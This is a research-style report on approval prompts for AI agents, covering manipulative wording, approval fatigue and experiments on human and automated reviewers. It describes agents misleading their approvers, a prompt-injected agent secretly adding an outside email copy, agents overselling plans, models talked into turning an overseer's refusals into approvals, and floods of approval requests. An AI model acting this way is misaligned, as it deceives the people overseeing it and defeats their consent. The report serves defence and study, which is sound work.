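# Manipulative approval prompts and confirmation fatigue in AI agents

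## What an approval prompt is and how its wording can mislead

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it send email, move files, spend money or run commands. Many agents stop before an action with consequences and ask a person to allow or refuse it. This request is called an approval prompt, and it is a very common safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found some form of approval prompt in 15.

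An approval prompt works as a safeguard only if the person knows what they are allowing. They may not know if the prompt misdescribes the action or pushes them to approve it. They may also miss an accurate description if they have stopped reading after dozens of prompts.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to give a contractor, Dana, access to a folder of brochure files. The agent can reach the storage service only through a host, the program that runs the agent, passes on its requests and shows prompts to the user. Hosts can connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for third-party tools.

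The supplier of the storage tool writes the text describing it before the user types anything. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers this exchange, specifies that each tool comes with a name, an optional display title, a description of what it does and a list of the arguments it accepts. The host fetches these, and the model picks a tool based on its understanding of the task. The agent uses the description to make that choice, and the user may see the same description later in the approval prompt.

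The agent then writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments, which here are the folder, Dana's email address and the level of access. Some of these values come from the user's message. Others may come from material the agent has read, such as an address in an old email. Usually the agent also writes a separate description, a sentence or two about what it is going to do and why. The storage service acts on the arguments and normally never receives the description.

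Next the call reaches the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and authorization, and the host can run the call, block it or ask the user. Its choice depends on the product's rules and the user's earlier settings, and does not always match what the user expects. When Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*, they saw the Claude chatbot approve the creation of an email draft by itself while its "Needs approval" setting was on.

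If the host does ask, the prompt can contain text from all four parties.

| What the person sees | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Heading, warnings, button labels | The host's designers |
| Tool name, title and description | The tool's supplier |
| Arguments, such as recipient or access level | The agent, often copying from the user or from content it has read |
| Explanation of the action | The agent |
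| The original task, if the prompt repeats it | The user |
| A question that arrives while the tool is running | The tool's supplier |

How much of this appears differs from product to product. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a design in which the agent puts the question in its own chat and the answer comes back through the same chat, where the agent can also write. Other products send a card to the user's phone. That puts the click out of the agent's reach, but if the agent supplied the text on the card, the user is still approving a description and not the call. (A host can avoid this by building the card from the tool call, which makes it a trusted card.)

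Once the person clicks to approve, the host sends the call to the supplier's server, which carries it out and returns a result. In a well-built system, the call that runs is the one the host held for approval, even if the text above the button describes it inaccurately.

The supplier may get another chance to address the user at this point through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a tool pause partway and ask the user a question in the supplier's own words. Model Context Protocol (2026) gave a confirmation as one example when it announced the July version of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the receiving software to show which server sent the request and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. The wording gets less scrutiny. In the MCP software that Kodathala and colleagues tested, the supplier's message passed through unchanged.

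### Fatigue and manipulation are different problems

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval prompts as they repeat. It can happen without anyone intending it, even when every prompt is honest. Wang and colleagues describe a developer who asks a coding agent to reorganise a login module and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and outside request. They say users turn into "OK-button machines".

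Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a rough estimate of the effect. Testers blocked about 17% of plainly dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The early rate is already very low, so repetition within a session can explain only part of the failure.

Manipulative wording is text that gets approval through pressure, omission or misleading framing instead of an accurate description of the action. A single prompt can mislead even someone who reads every word, if it leaves out an important fact about the action. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so an agent that misdescribes its plan by mistake can also produce manipulative wording.

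Misleading prompts and confirmation fatigue make each other worse. Someone who has stopped reading closely will take in the heading and perhaps the first line, so a misleading prompt only has to look acceptable at a glance. If every prompt sounds urgent, people learn to ignore urgency, and long-winded prompts use up attention they will need for later requests. *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a 2025 study of dark patterns in language model output, lists a similar problem called "interaction padding", in which replies are too wordy or include too many follow-up questions.

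An attacker can also cause fatigue on purpose. Kodathala and colleagues treat this as a separate attack, in which a compromised agent keeps sending approval requests until the user accepts one. They compare it with the flood of login notifications used to wear down someone whose password has been stolen. The prompts in such a flood could all be accurate. Misleading wording and fatigue therefore need different remedies, because accurate wording doesn't help a person who has stopped reading, and a single misleading prompt can deceive someone even when the number of prompts is limited.

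### The main kinds of manipulative wording

The two approval prompts below are for the same tool call. Both are examples invented for this report.

> Neutral wording: Share the folder "Spring brochure" (14 files) with dana@example.com. Dana will be able to read, change and delete the files until you remove her access.
>
> Buttons: Allow / Don't allow

> Wording with pressure: Dana is stuck and the print slot closes in a few minutes! IT recommends this routine ACL sync, and everyone else on the project has already said yes.
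>
> Buttons: Allow / No, I'm happy to let Dana down

The second version packs in seven kinds of manipulative wording, more than a real prompt is likely to hold:

- False urgency invents a deadline, or exaggerates a real one, so that checking feels like a cost. Here it is the print slot.
- Shaming a refusal attaches an insult or a confession to the "no" button. Designers call this confirmshaming. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) has an example from a cancellation page, where users who want to leave must click an option that labels them cold-blooded.
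- Claims that others agree make the approver the odd one out. The user has no quick way of asking everyone else on the project.
- Borrowed authority attributes the request to someone the user would normally obey, such as an IT department, a bank or the product's own security team.
- Played-down consequences make the action sound smaller than it is. "Routine" does that work here.
- Omission leaves out a fact that would change the decision. The second version does not mention that Dana can delete the files, and it gives neither the folder nor her address.
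- Vague or needlessly technical language hides the action behind words the reader won't question. An ACL is an access control list, the record of who may open what. Few people who share a brochure need to know that.

Not every reason in a prompt is suspect. If the print slot really does close in ten minutes, the user would want to know. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents sway one another, distinguishes persuasion from deception and coercion. Persuasion offers information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. Deception puts false premises into that reasoning, and coercion threatens and imposes negative consequences. By those definitions, a true deadline is at most persuasion and an invented one is deception, even though the wording may be identical.

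It matters to a defender which of the seven can be checked against the tool call. The host can read from the call that the access level is "edit", that there are 14 files and which address will receive them, so it can fill in what the text omits and restate plainly what the text blurs or plays down. The host has no such record of the print deadline, the IT department's opinion or the rest of the team's views, so it can usually only mark claims about them as unverified or leave them out. Shaming makes no claim about the action, so there is nothing to check, and a host that writes its own buttons can leave it out.

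### Where the wording comes from

The most direct source of misleading wording is a dishonest tool supplier. It writes the tool's name and description, and can also write to the user during a call through elicitation. Under MCP's rules, hosts should treat part of this text, the annotations that describe how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The agent also reads the tool description and may repeat the supplier's claims in its own explanation, leaving the user with no sign of where they came from.

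In prompt injection, an attacker the user may never have dealt with hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while doing its job. This is possible because agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data", as Michael and Roesner put it. Users sometimes enable the attack without meaning to. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

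The effect on the approval prompt can be slight. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user wants a report sent to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address. The agent's description gives the right file, recipient and subject line but leaves out the copy. The supplier of the email tool has done nothing wrong, and the user who reads the description sees exactly what they asked for.

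An agent can also oversell its own plan without an attacker's involvement. It needs approval to finish its task, so it may describe a step as safer or more necessary than it is. It may also describe the step incorrectly by mistake. Smith and colleagues found that every model they tested could turn an automated overseer's refusals into approvals. But they had instructed the models to try, so the result doesn't show how often models do this unprompted.

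The last source is the host product, whose designers decide which button stands out, what the default is and how the option to refuse is worded. They have a commercial reason to prefer approval, since each prompt slows the agent and a refusal may leave the task undone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) defines dark patterns as manipulative interface designs that exploit mental shortcuts to steer users against their interests. Familiar examples are pre-checked boxes and countdown timers. A language model can also write manipulative text on the spot, tailored to the person reading it.

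An "always allow" button shows how hard it is to tell a dark pattern from a legitimate design. It is a reasonable response to too many prompts, but Wang and colleagues object that it silently widens what the agent may do. Whether it counts as a dark pattern probably depends on how strongly the design pushes a tired user towards it and how easily they can revoke the permission.

Researchers have not given the four sources equal attention. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions. Ten guard against a well-meaning agent that goes wrong because of injection or error, and six guard against third-party tools. Only one treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary. This gap matters because a host that strips out the supplier's and the agent's text deals with much of the first three sources but does nothing about the fourth, where the host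 itself writes the misleading text.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Experiments on people come closest to showing how often someone approves a harmful request, and whether the wording or the number of earlier prompts changes that. The researchers planted the harmful request, so they know that the right answer is to reject it. But the setting is artificial. Anthropic's testers, for example, knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

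Usage data from real work can show what share of prompts people approve, but a 95% approval rate could result from careless clicking or from an agent that mostly asks for sensible things. Reports from individual users can establish that a failure happened, but not how often it happens.

A code audit can establish who can put text into a prompt and whether the call a person approved is the call that runs. It cannot show whether anyone would be fooled, because no person takes part. Simulations have a similar limit, because a script or a language model stands in for the approver. Kodathala and colleagues state that they have no data from human subjects and make no claim about how often people catch attacks.

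Benchmarks for classifiers, the programs that try to detect manipulative wording, measure how well their verdicts match the labels in a test set. These benchmarks don't measure how users respond when they see a verdict as a warning. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier work in which people who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

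## Studies of consent screens and security warnings before AI agents

Websites, phones and browsers showed people "allow" prompts long before AI agents did. Researchers tested those prompts in the field, in two cases on about 80,000 people each, and research on agents draws on their findings. Some of the studies are about wording and design that steer people towards agreement, and others are about what happens when the same kind of request keeps appearing.

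### Pressure on shopping sites

The best-known collection of manipulative wording comes from online shops. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) built a crawler that behaved like a shopper, opening product pages, putting items in the cart and going on towards the checkout. It covered about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 English-language sites. The researchers split the pages into short pieces of text, used software to group similar pieces, and then read through the groups themselves. They counted 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, or about 11%.

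| Type of dark pattern | Instances | Nearest equivalent in an approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | 632 | False urgency |
| Countdown timer | 393 | False urgency |
| Message about what other shoppers are doing | 313 | Claims that others agree |
| Confirmshaming | 169 | Shaming a refusal |
| "Ends soon" message with no deadline | 88 | False urgency |
| Trick question | 9 | Vague language |
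| Hidden costs | 5 | Omission |

Messages about low stock or a closing deal make up more than 60% of the collection. Hidden costs hardly appear, probably because a crawler that collects text can detect a countdown more easily than a missing fact. Mathur and colleagues call their total a lower bound, since they looked only at text and only at the pages between product and checkout. The lack of data on omissions matters for approval prompts, because failing to mention a second recipient or the right to delete files can do more harm than adding an exclamation mark.

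Not all 1,818 instances are false, since a shop may really have three coats left. Every four hours for five days, the researchers revisited sites with changing messages to check them, and they identified 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites. They also found 22 outside companies that supply shops with ready-made dark patterns.

Researchers have since used the collection to train text classifiers. It contains fewer distinct texts than its reported total. For *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, Yada, Feng and colleagues (2022) removed missing and duplicate entries, which left 1,178 texts.

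### How much design changes the answer

A crawl can show how common a dark pattern is, but measuring its effect takes an experiment. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered people a data protection and identity theft plan. A control group saw the offer without dark patterns, a second group saw it with mild ones, and a third saw it with aggressive ones. The participants learned only at the end that the researchers had deceived them for the study.

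Strahilevitz (2022) reports in slides for California's privacy regulator that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people shown the mild version and 42% of those shown the aggressive version.

Counting people who abandoned the survey partway through as refusals lowers the two higher figures to 25% and 37%. The size of that correction implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group quit. Quitting is harder for an agent's user, because the task usually stays unfinished until someone answers the prompt.

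These rates compare whole designs, so they don't show which element a host's designers should remove first. Research on cookie pop-ups is more useful for that. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports both a survey and an experiment. European law requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed. The researchers turned part of this requirement into three tests that software could run: the user must take a clear action to agree, refusing everything must be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box may be pre-ticked. Of 680 popular sites in the United Kingdom, 11.8% passed all three tests. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere.

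For the experiment, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. The extension rotated eight designs and collected 1,280 answers. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants could still refuse, but they had to open another page to do it. They gave about 93% of their responses without going past the first page. Nouwens and colleagues conclude that anything a user has to click or scroll to reach "might as well not exist".

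That finding applies directly to an approval prompt that shows "Allow" but puts "Don't allow" in a menu. It also applies to a prompt that shows the agent's summary first and puts the recipient's address under "Details", where most people will never see it.

Putting more detail on the first page lowered acceptance. A list of the purposes for which companies would use the data cut acceptance by about 9 points, and a list of the companies themselves cut it by 20. Showing both lists together cut it by only 12, so more detail didn't always lower acceptance further. The drop from the company list doesn't prove that people become careful once they see who gets their data, because the researchers had filled part of that list with gibberish names and unfamiliar foreign companies, which may have put people off by themselves.

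Blocking the page did not change which answer people gave, but it made them less likely to ignore the pop-up. Of the 133 ignored pop-ups, 106 were banners that left the page usable. An approval prompt that holds up the agent is more like a pop-up that blocks the page, so people will answer it, though not necessarily after careful thought.

The sample of forty people was small, and most were young and university-educated, but later work found a similar result. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) also had people install a browser extension that randomised consent designs, and hiding the options behind an extra click was again the most effective dark pattern. Purely visual changes had smaller effects. In their preliminary draft, people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns, so a fair design still leaves a high rate of agreement, some of which may be casual.

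*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) is a field study of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over four months. Utz and colleagues varied the position of the consent notice, the number of choices, and the use of emphasis or pre-selected options. As Nouwens and colleagues summarise the results, acceptance rose from almost nobody to a large majority when the options were pre-selected. The equivalent for an agent would be an "always allow" box that is ticked in advance.

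People don't necessarily endorse what they clicked. At the end of the cookie experiment, participants saw a chart of their own answers, and only five agreed without reservation that it matched the privacy they wanted. When asked about the mismatch, the others most often blamed the interface. They said it blocked their way to the site and appeared too often, and some felt it had forced them to accept. One participant who always accepted said they "just did it to make the window go away".

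### Agreement by recognition

That remark suggests another explanation for high consent rates: people respond to the kind of window they see and hardly to its contents. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested this on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The twelve versions of the consent dialog they used differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the button text.

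Polite requests, and buttons that made it clear the choice was voluntary, lowered the rate of consent, although earlier social psychology had given reason to expect that politeness would raise it. The researchers used response times and visits to the help page to tell careful answers from automatic ones. Their data suggest that politeness has a small positive effect, but that automatic responses outweigh it. Years of software licence agreements had taught people to click through similar dialogs, and the more closely a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more blindly they accepted it. Polite wording reduced that resemblance, so fewer people accepted automatically.

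Rewriting approval prompts may not be enough to fix them. A neutral, well-edited prompt can still fail if it looks like many others, and users may approve a prompt just because it looks official.

In 2012, Felt and colleagues found a similar weakness in the screens that listed an Android app's permissions before installation. Few users paid attention to the screens or understood them, according to the summary of that work in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Getting people to look at a permission list doesn't help much if they can't tell what the permissions allow. The screens also appeared after users had already decided that they wanted the app.

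### How habituation works

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. It is a basic form of learning, common to people and animals, and it doesn't require laziness or a decision to stop reading. With a security prompt it goes roughly like this:

1. On first sight the person looks at the prompt properly, because it is new and might matter.
2. The brain retains how the prompt looked. Next time, the person recognises the layout and the buttons before reading anything, and looks less closely.
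3. The person clicks "allow" and nothing bad happens. The click also clears an obstacle, which is a small reward.
4. After more repetitions the look of the prompt is enough to set off the click. The text can now change without the person noticing.
5. Other prompts in a similar style set off the same click, including some that the person has never seen before.

Psychologists would distinguish the loss of attention from the habit of clicking, but with prompts the two build up together. They also make a single dangerous request hard to catch among many harmless ones, because users learn from each harmless prompt not to read the next.

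In a 2015 experiment, Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed people repeated security warnings inside an fMRI scanner, which uses changes in blood flow to track brain activity. Activity in the areas that process images dropped markedly by the second viewing of a warning and declined further after that. Attention therefore starts to fall much sooner than the term "warning fatigue" suggests, and long before anyone would complain of too many prompts.

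They then tried a remedy, the polymorphic warning, which kept the same message but looked different each time, for example in its colours or movement. The brain's response to these warnings declined more slowly.

In 2018, the group published a longer study that used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people through a working week. Attention recovered only partly between days, so each day began from a lower point. A three-week field experiment then tested permission warnings on people's own phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

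Changing a prompt's appearance brings back some attention, but it doesn't make the prompt easier to understand, and it draws attention to harmless requests as readily as to dangerous ones. It may also weaken security, because users will find it harder to recognise a fake prompt if genuine ones look different every time. A host might make better use of the same finding by keeping routine prompts plain and saving a distinct look for actions that are unusual or hard to undo. That only works if the host can tell which actions those are and doesn't use the distinct look too often.

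### Warnings that people heeded

People do pay attention to some security warnings. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that most people turned back when Chrome or Firefox warned them of malicious software or a phishing site. They used data the browsers had collected in normal use, covering millions of warnings, and counted how often people went on to the site anyway.

Results varied more for certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a site's identity. Chrome users clicked through most of them, while Firefox users clicked through a much smaller share. The danger was much the same in both browsers, so a fixed human tendency to ignore warnings can't explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

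It is less clear which part of the design was responsible. The Firefox warning took more clicks to dismiss, and Firefox could remember an exception, so users didn't have to see the same warning on every visit. The browsers may also have had different kinds of users.

How often a warning is right probably matters too. Malware warnings are rare and usually correct, whereas many certificate warnings come from a harmless mistake in a site's setup. Clicking through a dozen certificate warnings without harm teaches people, correctly, that they are often false alarms, but it gives them no practice in spotting a real threat.

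Akhawe and Felt's findings are consistent with the studies of habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues measured how attention to a warning changes as it repeats, while Akhawe and Felt measured how people respond to particular warnings at whatever frequency they normally see them. A rare, specific warning with a safe default can work well, but it would probably work less well if it appeared twenty times a day.

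### Repeated login requests and number matching

The closest earlier case to a flood of approval prompts comes from login security. As a second check on logins, many organisations send an approval request to the account owner's phone after someone enters the password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger that request at will. If the owner refuses, the attacker tries again, perhaps late at night, until the owner gives in, taps the wrong button or decides the system must be faulty.

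In September 2022 Uber described a breach of this kind. An attacker with a contractor's password kept trying to log in, and the contractor at first didn't approve the requests but eventually accepted one. The early refusals were correct, but an attacker who can keep asking without penalty needs only one approval.

Number matching requires the account owner to approve a login by typing a short number from the login screen into their phone. Microsoft made this compulsory for push approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. A stray tap no longer approves a login, and an owner who didn't start the login has no number to type, since it appears on the attacker's screen. Typing the number also makes the owner pay attention to the login for a moment, which interrupts the automatic click.

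Of these, the missing number is the most important because it protects even someone who isn't paying attention. A tired person can tap "approve" by reflex but can't type a number they have never seen. Wearing the victim down with notifications is therefore no longer enough. The attacker also has to get the number to the victim, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the IT department, or by luring the victim to a fake login page that passes the number along.

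Number matching would not give an agent's approval prompt the same protection. It works because the fraudulent login begins on somebody else's screen, whereas a harmful tool call normally begins in the user's own session, as part of a task the user started. In the brochure example, the user could copy the number correctly and still give Dana the right to delete the files. Copying the number would show that a person was present, which offers some protection against an accidental click, but the number would have no connection to what the person was approving.

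Agent hosts can still use the general approach of asking the user for an answer that will match the request only if the request is correct. A host might ask the user to pick the intended recipient from a list before it shows the one in the tool call. A user who wanted a report to go to their boss could then catch a different address. This takes time, so it could only suit a small number of serious actions.

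### What carries over to agents

The design findings probably transfer best to AI agents. There is little reason to think that a hidden refusal option, a pre-ticked box or information placed below the first layer works differently when a language model is behind the request. The exact percentages are less likely to transfer because they come from cookie notices and an unwanted subscription, where agreeing usually does little harm or can be undone later.

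Those studies also have no correct choice against which to judge people's decisions. Someone who accepts cookies may not mind them, so a higher acceptance rate is evidence that the design influenced people, but not that they chose wrongly. With an agent, approving a harmful action is a mistake, and so is refusing a useful one. A design that made people refuse everything would do well in a study that counted only acceptances, even though it would make the agent useless.

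A cookie pop-up interrupts people on behalf of the website, whereas an approval prompt comes from an assistant working for the user and proposes an action that is supposed to advance the user's goal. This gives the user a good reason to say yes and may make a bad request look like progress. But the user also knows what they asked for, unlike a visitor to a website with hundreds of advertising partners. A prompt could use that knowledge by repeating the original request next to the proposed action.

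In the cookie experiment, a pop-up appeared on every fourth page, and participants took between four days and three weeks to get through all of them. A coding agent can produce dozens of prompts in one session, so users may have no overnight break in which their attention recovers. Agent prompts also tend to share one layout while their contents change, so if people respond to the layout, they may miss changes in the contents. The older studies give reason to expect that attention to agent prompts will decline, but only experiments with agents can show how much.

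The largest difference is that a browser warning about a malicious site contains, at least in principle, what the person needs to know, while an agent's request may not. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through the task, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user already permits the tool, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

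Nothing in that prompt is false, and a fully attentive person with a prominent "Don't allow" button could still approve it. To refuse, they would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier and connect it with the limit they set at the start. Plainer wording and fewer prompts can't give them that information. The host has to record where the file's contents came from and show the user the connection when it asks for approval.

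## Experiments on people who approve agent actions

Research on cookie notices and browser warnings suggests that people will approve agents' requests too readily. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this directly with agents, and their results vary widely. People refused fewer than one in seven dangerous requests in one experiment, and about three in four in another with the best of its four prompt designs. The participants had quite different tasks, so the set-ups matter as much as the percentages when interpreting these results.

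### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest of the five experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command ran.

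The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both stopped 137 commands, the reviewer alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
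| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the reviewer caught alone. People would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer let through if their refusals had been unrelated to its verdicts, but they refused 6. They mostly caught commands that the reviewer also caught. A person who saw only the few commands that passed the reviewer might read them more carefully or trust them more, but the experiment didn't test this.

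Refusals of dangerous commands fell over a session, from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the fastest clickers, that difference would account for some of the decline. Anthropic doesn't give the group sizes for the two figures. It does report that the reviewer's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise. The decline also fits the earlier research on habituation. The 5% refusal rate is close to the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse prompts of any kind, which is about 3%.

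Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the experiment in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default, and the comparison with human review was a main argument for the change. An outside company ran the sessions, which gives some protection against bias, but the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the rate at which the testers and the reviewer stopped harmless ones in the experiment. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about code. The announcement calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison calls them developers. Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands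 through.

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the human figure. Testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended partly on how risky the task felt, which suggests that people would take more care at work. But they also mentioned time and fatigue, and someone with a deadline has less time than a paid tester. Being part of an evaluation may also have made the testers more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what developers do on real projects, but it is good evidence that people can miss a plainly dangerous command among routine ones.

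### Deception that users did not notice

In Anthropic's test, a tester who read the command could have seen the danger. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which a compromised agent deceives its user while appearing to help. The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine scenarios, which took about 40 minutes in all. Participants used an agent for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and planning a trip.

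In every scenario, an attack had corrupted the agent's information, memory or tools. One agent favoured a job candidate because of text hidden in the candidate's CV. Another added ten dollars to a rival company's fare to make the attacker's ride service look cheaper. The email agent sent personal information to the attacker and then deleted the evidence.

Li and colleagues measured whether participants noticed the attack and did not count refusals. After the tasks, participants answered neutral questions, including whether they had seen anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. "Yes" or "unsure" counted as noticing. The headline figure of 8.6% is for people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start. Across all groups, which received different warnings, the rate was 14.1%. The rate was 2.7% when noticing required a correct description of how the attack worked, though this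 figure apparently covers only the disclaimer group.

The paper's numbers aren't fully consistent. Its methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results tables have groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the overall 14.1% fits only the group sizes in the tables. In another table, 85 people, or 28% of the sample, are listed as having perceived an attack. The most likely explanation is that 14.1% is the share of tasks in which someone noticed something, while the 85 are people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

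The study also had no honest agent for comparison, so we can't tell how often people would call an agent's output questionable when nothing was wrong, and some of the 8.6% may be false alarms. But participants could hardly have noticed some of the attacks from the screen. To catch the inflated fare, a user would have had to look up the price elsewhere, so a low rate in that task is weak evidence of how carefully people read.

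Technical expertise didn't help. With the disclaimer alone, people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed something wrong 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. They also noticed less often in the groups with stronger warnings, and in one of the coding scenarios none of them noticed the attack. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output and trust the process that produced it.

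Differences of three or four points between groups this small could easily arise by chance, so the results are weak evidence that experts do worse, but better evidence that a host shouldn't rely on a user's expertise as a safeguard. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate were also significantly less likely to notice than those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%).

About three-quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident participants noticed attacks at almost the same rate as the less confident (8.0% and 8.9%). Those who reported low trust in the agent's answers during the tasks noticed attacks at a rate of 23.2%, compared with 7.0% for the rest. This doesn't prove that distrust protects people, because someone who has just caught an agent in an error will trust it less.

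Knowing that a task was serious made little difference either. Participants rated the medical scenario the most dangerous of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the attack in it only 7.3% of the time.

### Watching an agent use manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues studied a different kind of oversight in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (preprint 2025). Their agents click and type on ordinary websites, where the sites' own dark patterns can mislead them. In the part with human participants, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and another eight while supervising Operator, an OpenAI agent. Each task contained one of 16 dark patterns, and the researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about them.

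Participants watched recordings of Operator at work instead of supervising it live, and they could pause the recordings. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
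| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Urgency | 100% | 100% |
| Shaming | 100% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their preprint's figures, avoidance rose for ten patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Each percentage is based on only about eleven people, so one person's choice can move it by nine points.

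Participants did better partly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so escaped a dark pattern they hadn't identified. They weren't reading the page more closely, and when asked afterwards, they had noticed fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent selected and missed everything around it, which the researchers call attentional tunneling. Thirteen said they had to guess the reasons for the agent's actions. Operator also accounts for some of the improvement, since the researchers chose it as the most robust of six agents they had tested.

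When the agent stopped to ask for approval, for example before placing an order, participants almost always checked the action. They accepted most other steps without much thought. This fits the browser research, in which people heeded rare and specific warnings. It also suggests that an occasional approval prompt before a purchase can work much better than one of fifty prompts in a coding session, but this behavior was observed in 22 people, and the experiment was not designed to measure it.

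### Interruptions and better evidence

Li and colleagues also tested whether warnings make people more alert. The weakest warning was the disclaimer at the start, which only 24% of participants noticed. Another group saw a small icon and reminder beside every answer, and 20.0% of them noticed an attack. The strongest warning was a dialog that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious and made them acknowledge it before continuing. In that group, 25.0% noticed an attack.

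The dialog appeared when there was something to find, but a real host would need a detector that could recognise the attack to time it that way. Even with this advantage, people did not report anything unusual in three-quarters of cases.

The dialog worked best where people could check the problem quickly. For cover letters, 40% of people noticed the problem with the dialog, compared with 6.3% with the disclaimer. For web searches, the rates were 50% and 9.8%. For travel plans and email, only 15% noticed with the dialog, compared with 8% to 9% with the disclaimer. If the group sizes in the results tables are correct, about 20 people did each scenario with the dialog, so these figures are rough. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between scenarios to the effort of checking. A reader can spot a strange spelling in a letter at a glance, but confirming an itinerary means redoing part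 of the task.

People who saw either of the two stronger warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of putting more evidence in the approval prompt, which gives people something to check, unlike a warning to be careful. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompt designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six harmful and six legitimate, in tasks that involved email, documents or purchasing.

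The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The next design added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller version also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done so far in chronological order. The last design contained the same facts, but it linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the earlier example of the auditor who should receive only summary totals, the prompt would state that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user would then decide whether that broke the instructions.

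| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions, arguments and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to their consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

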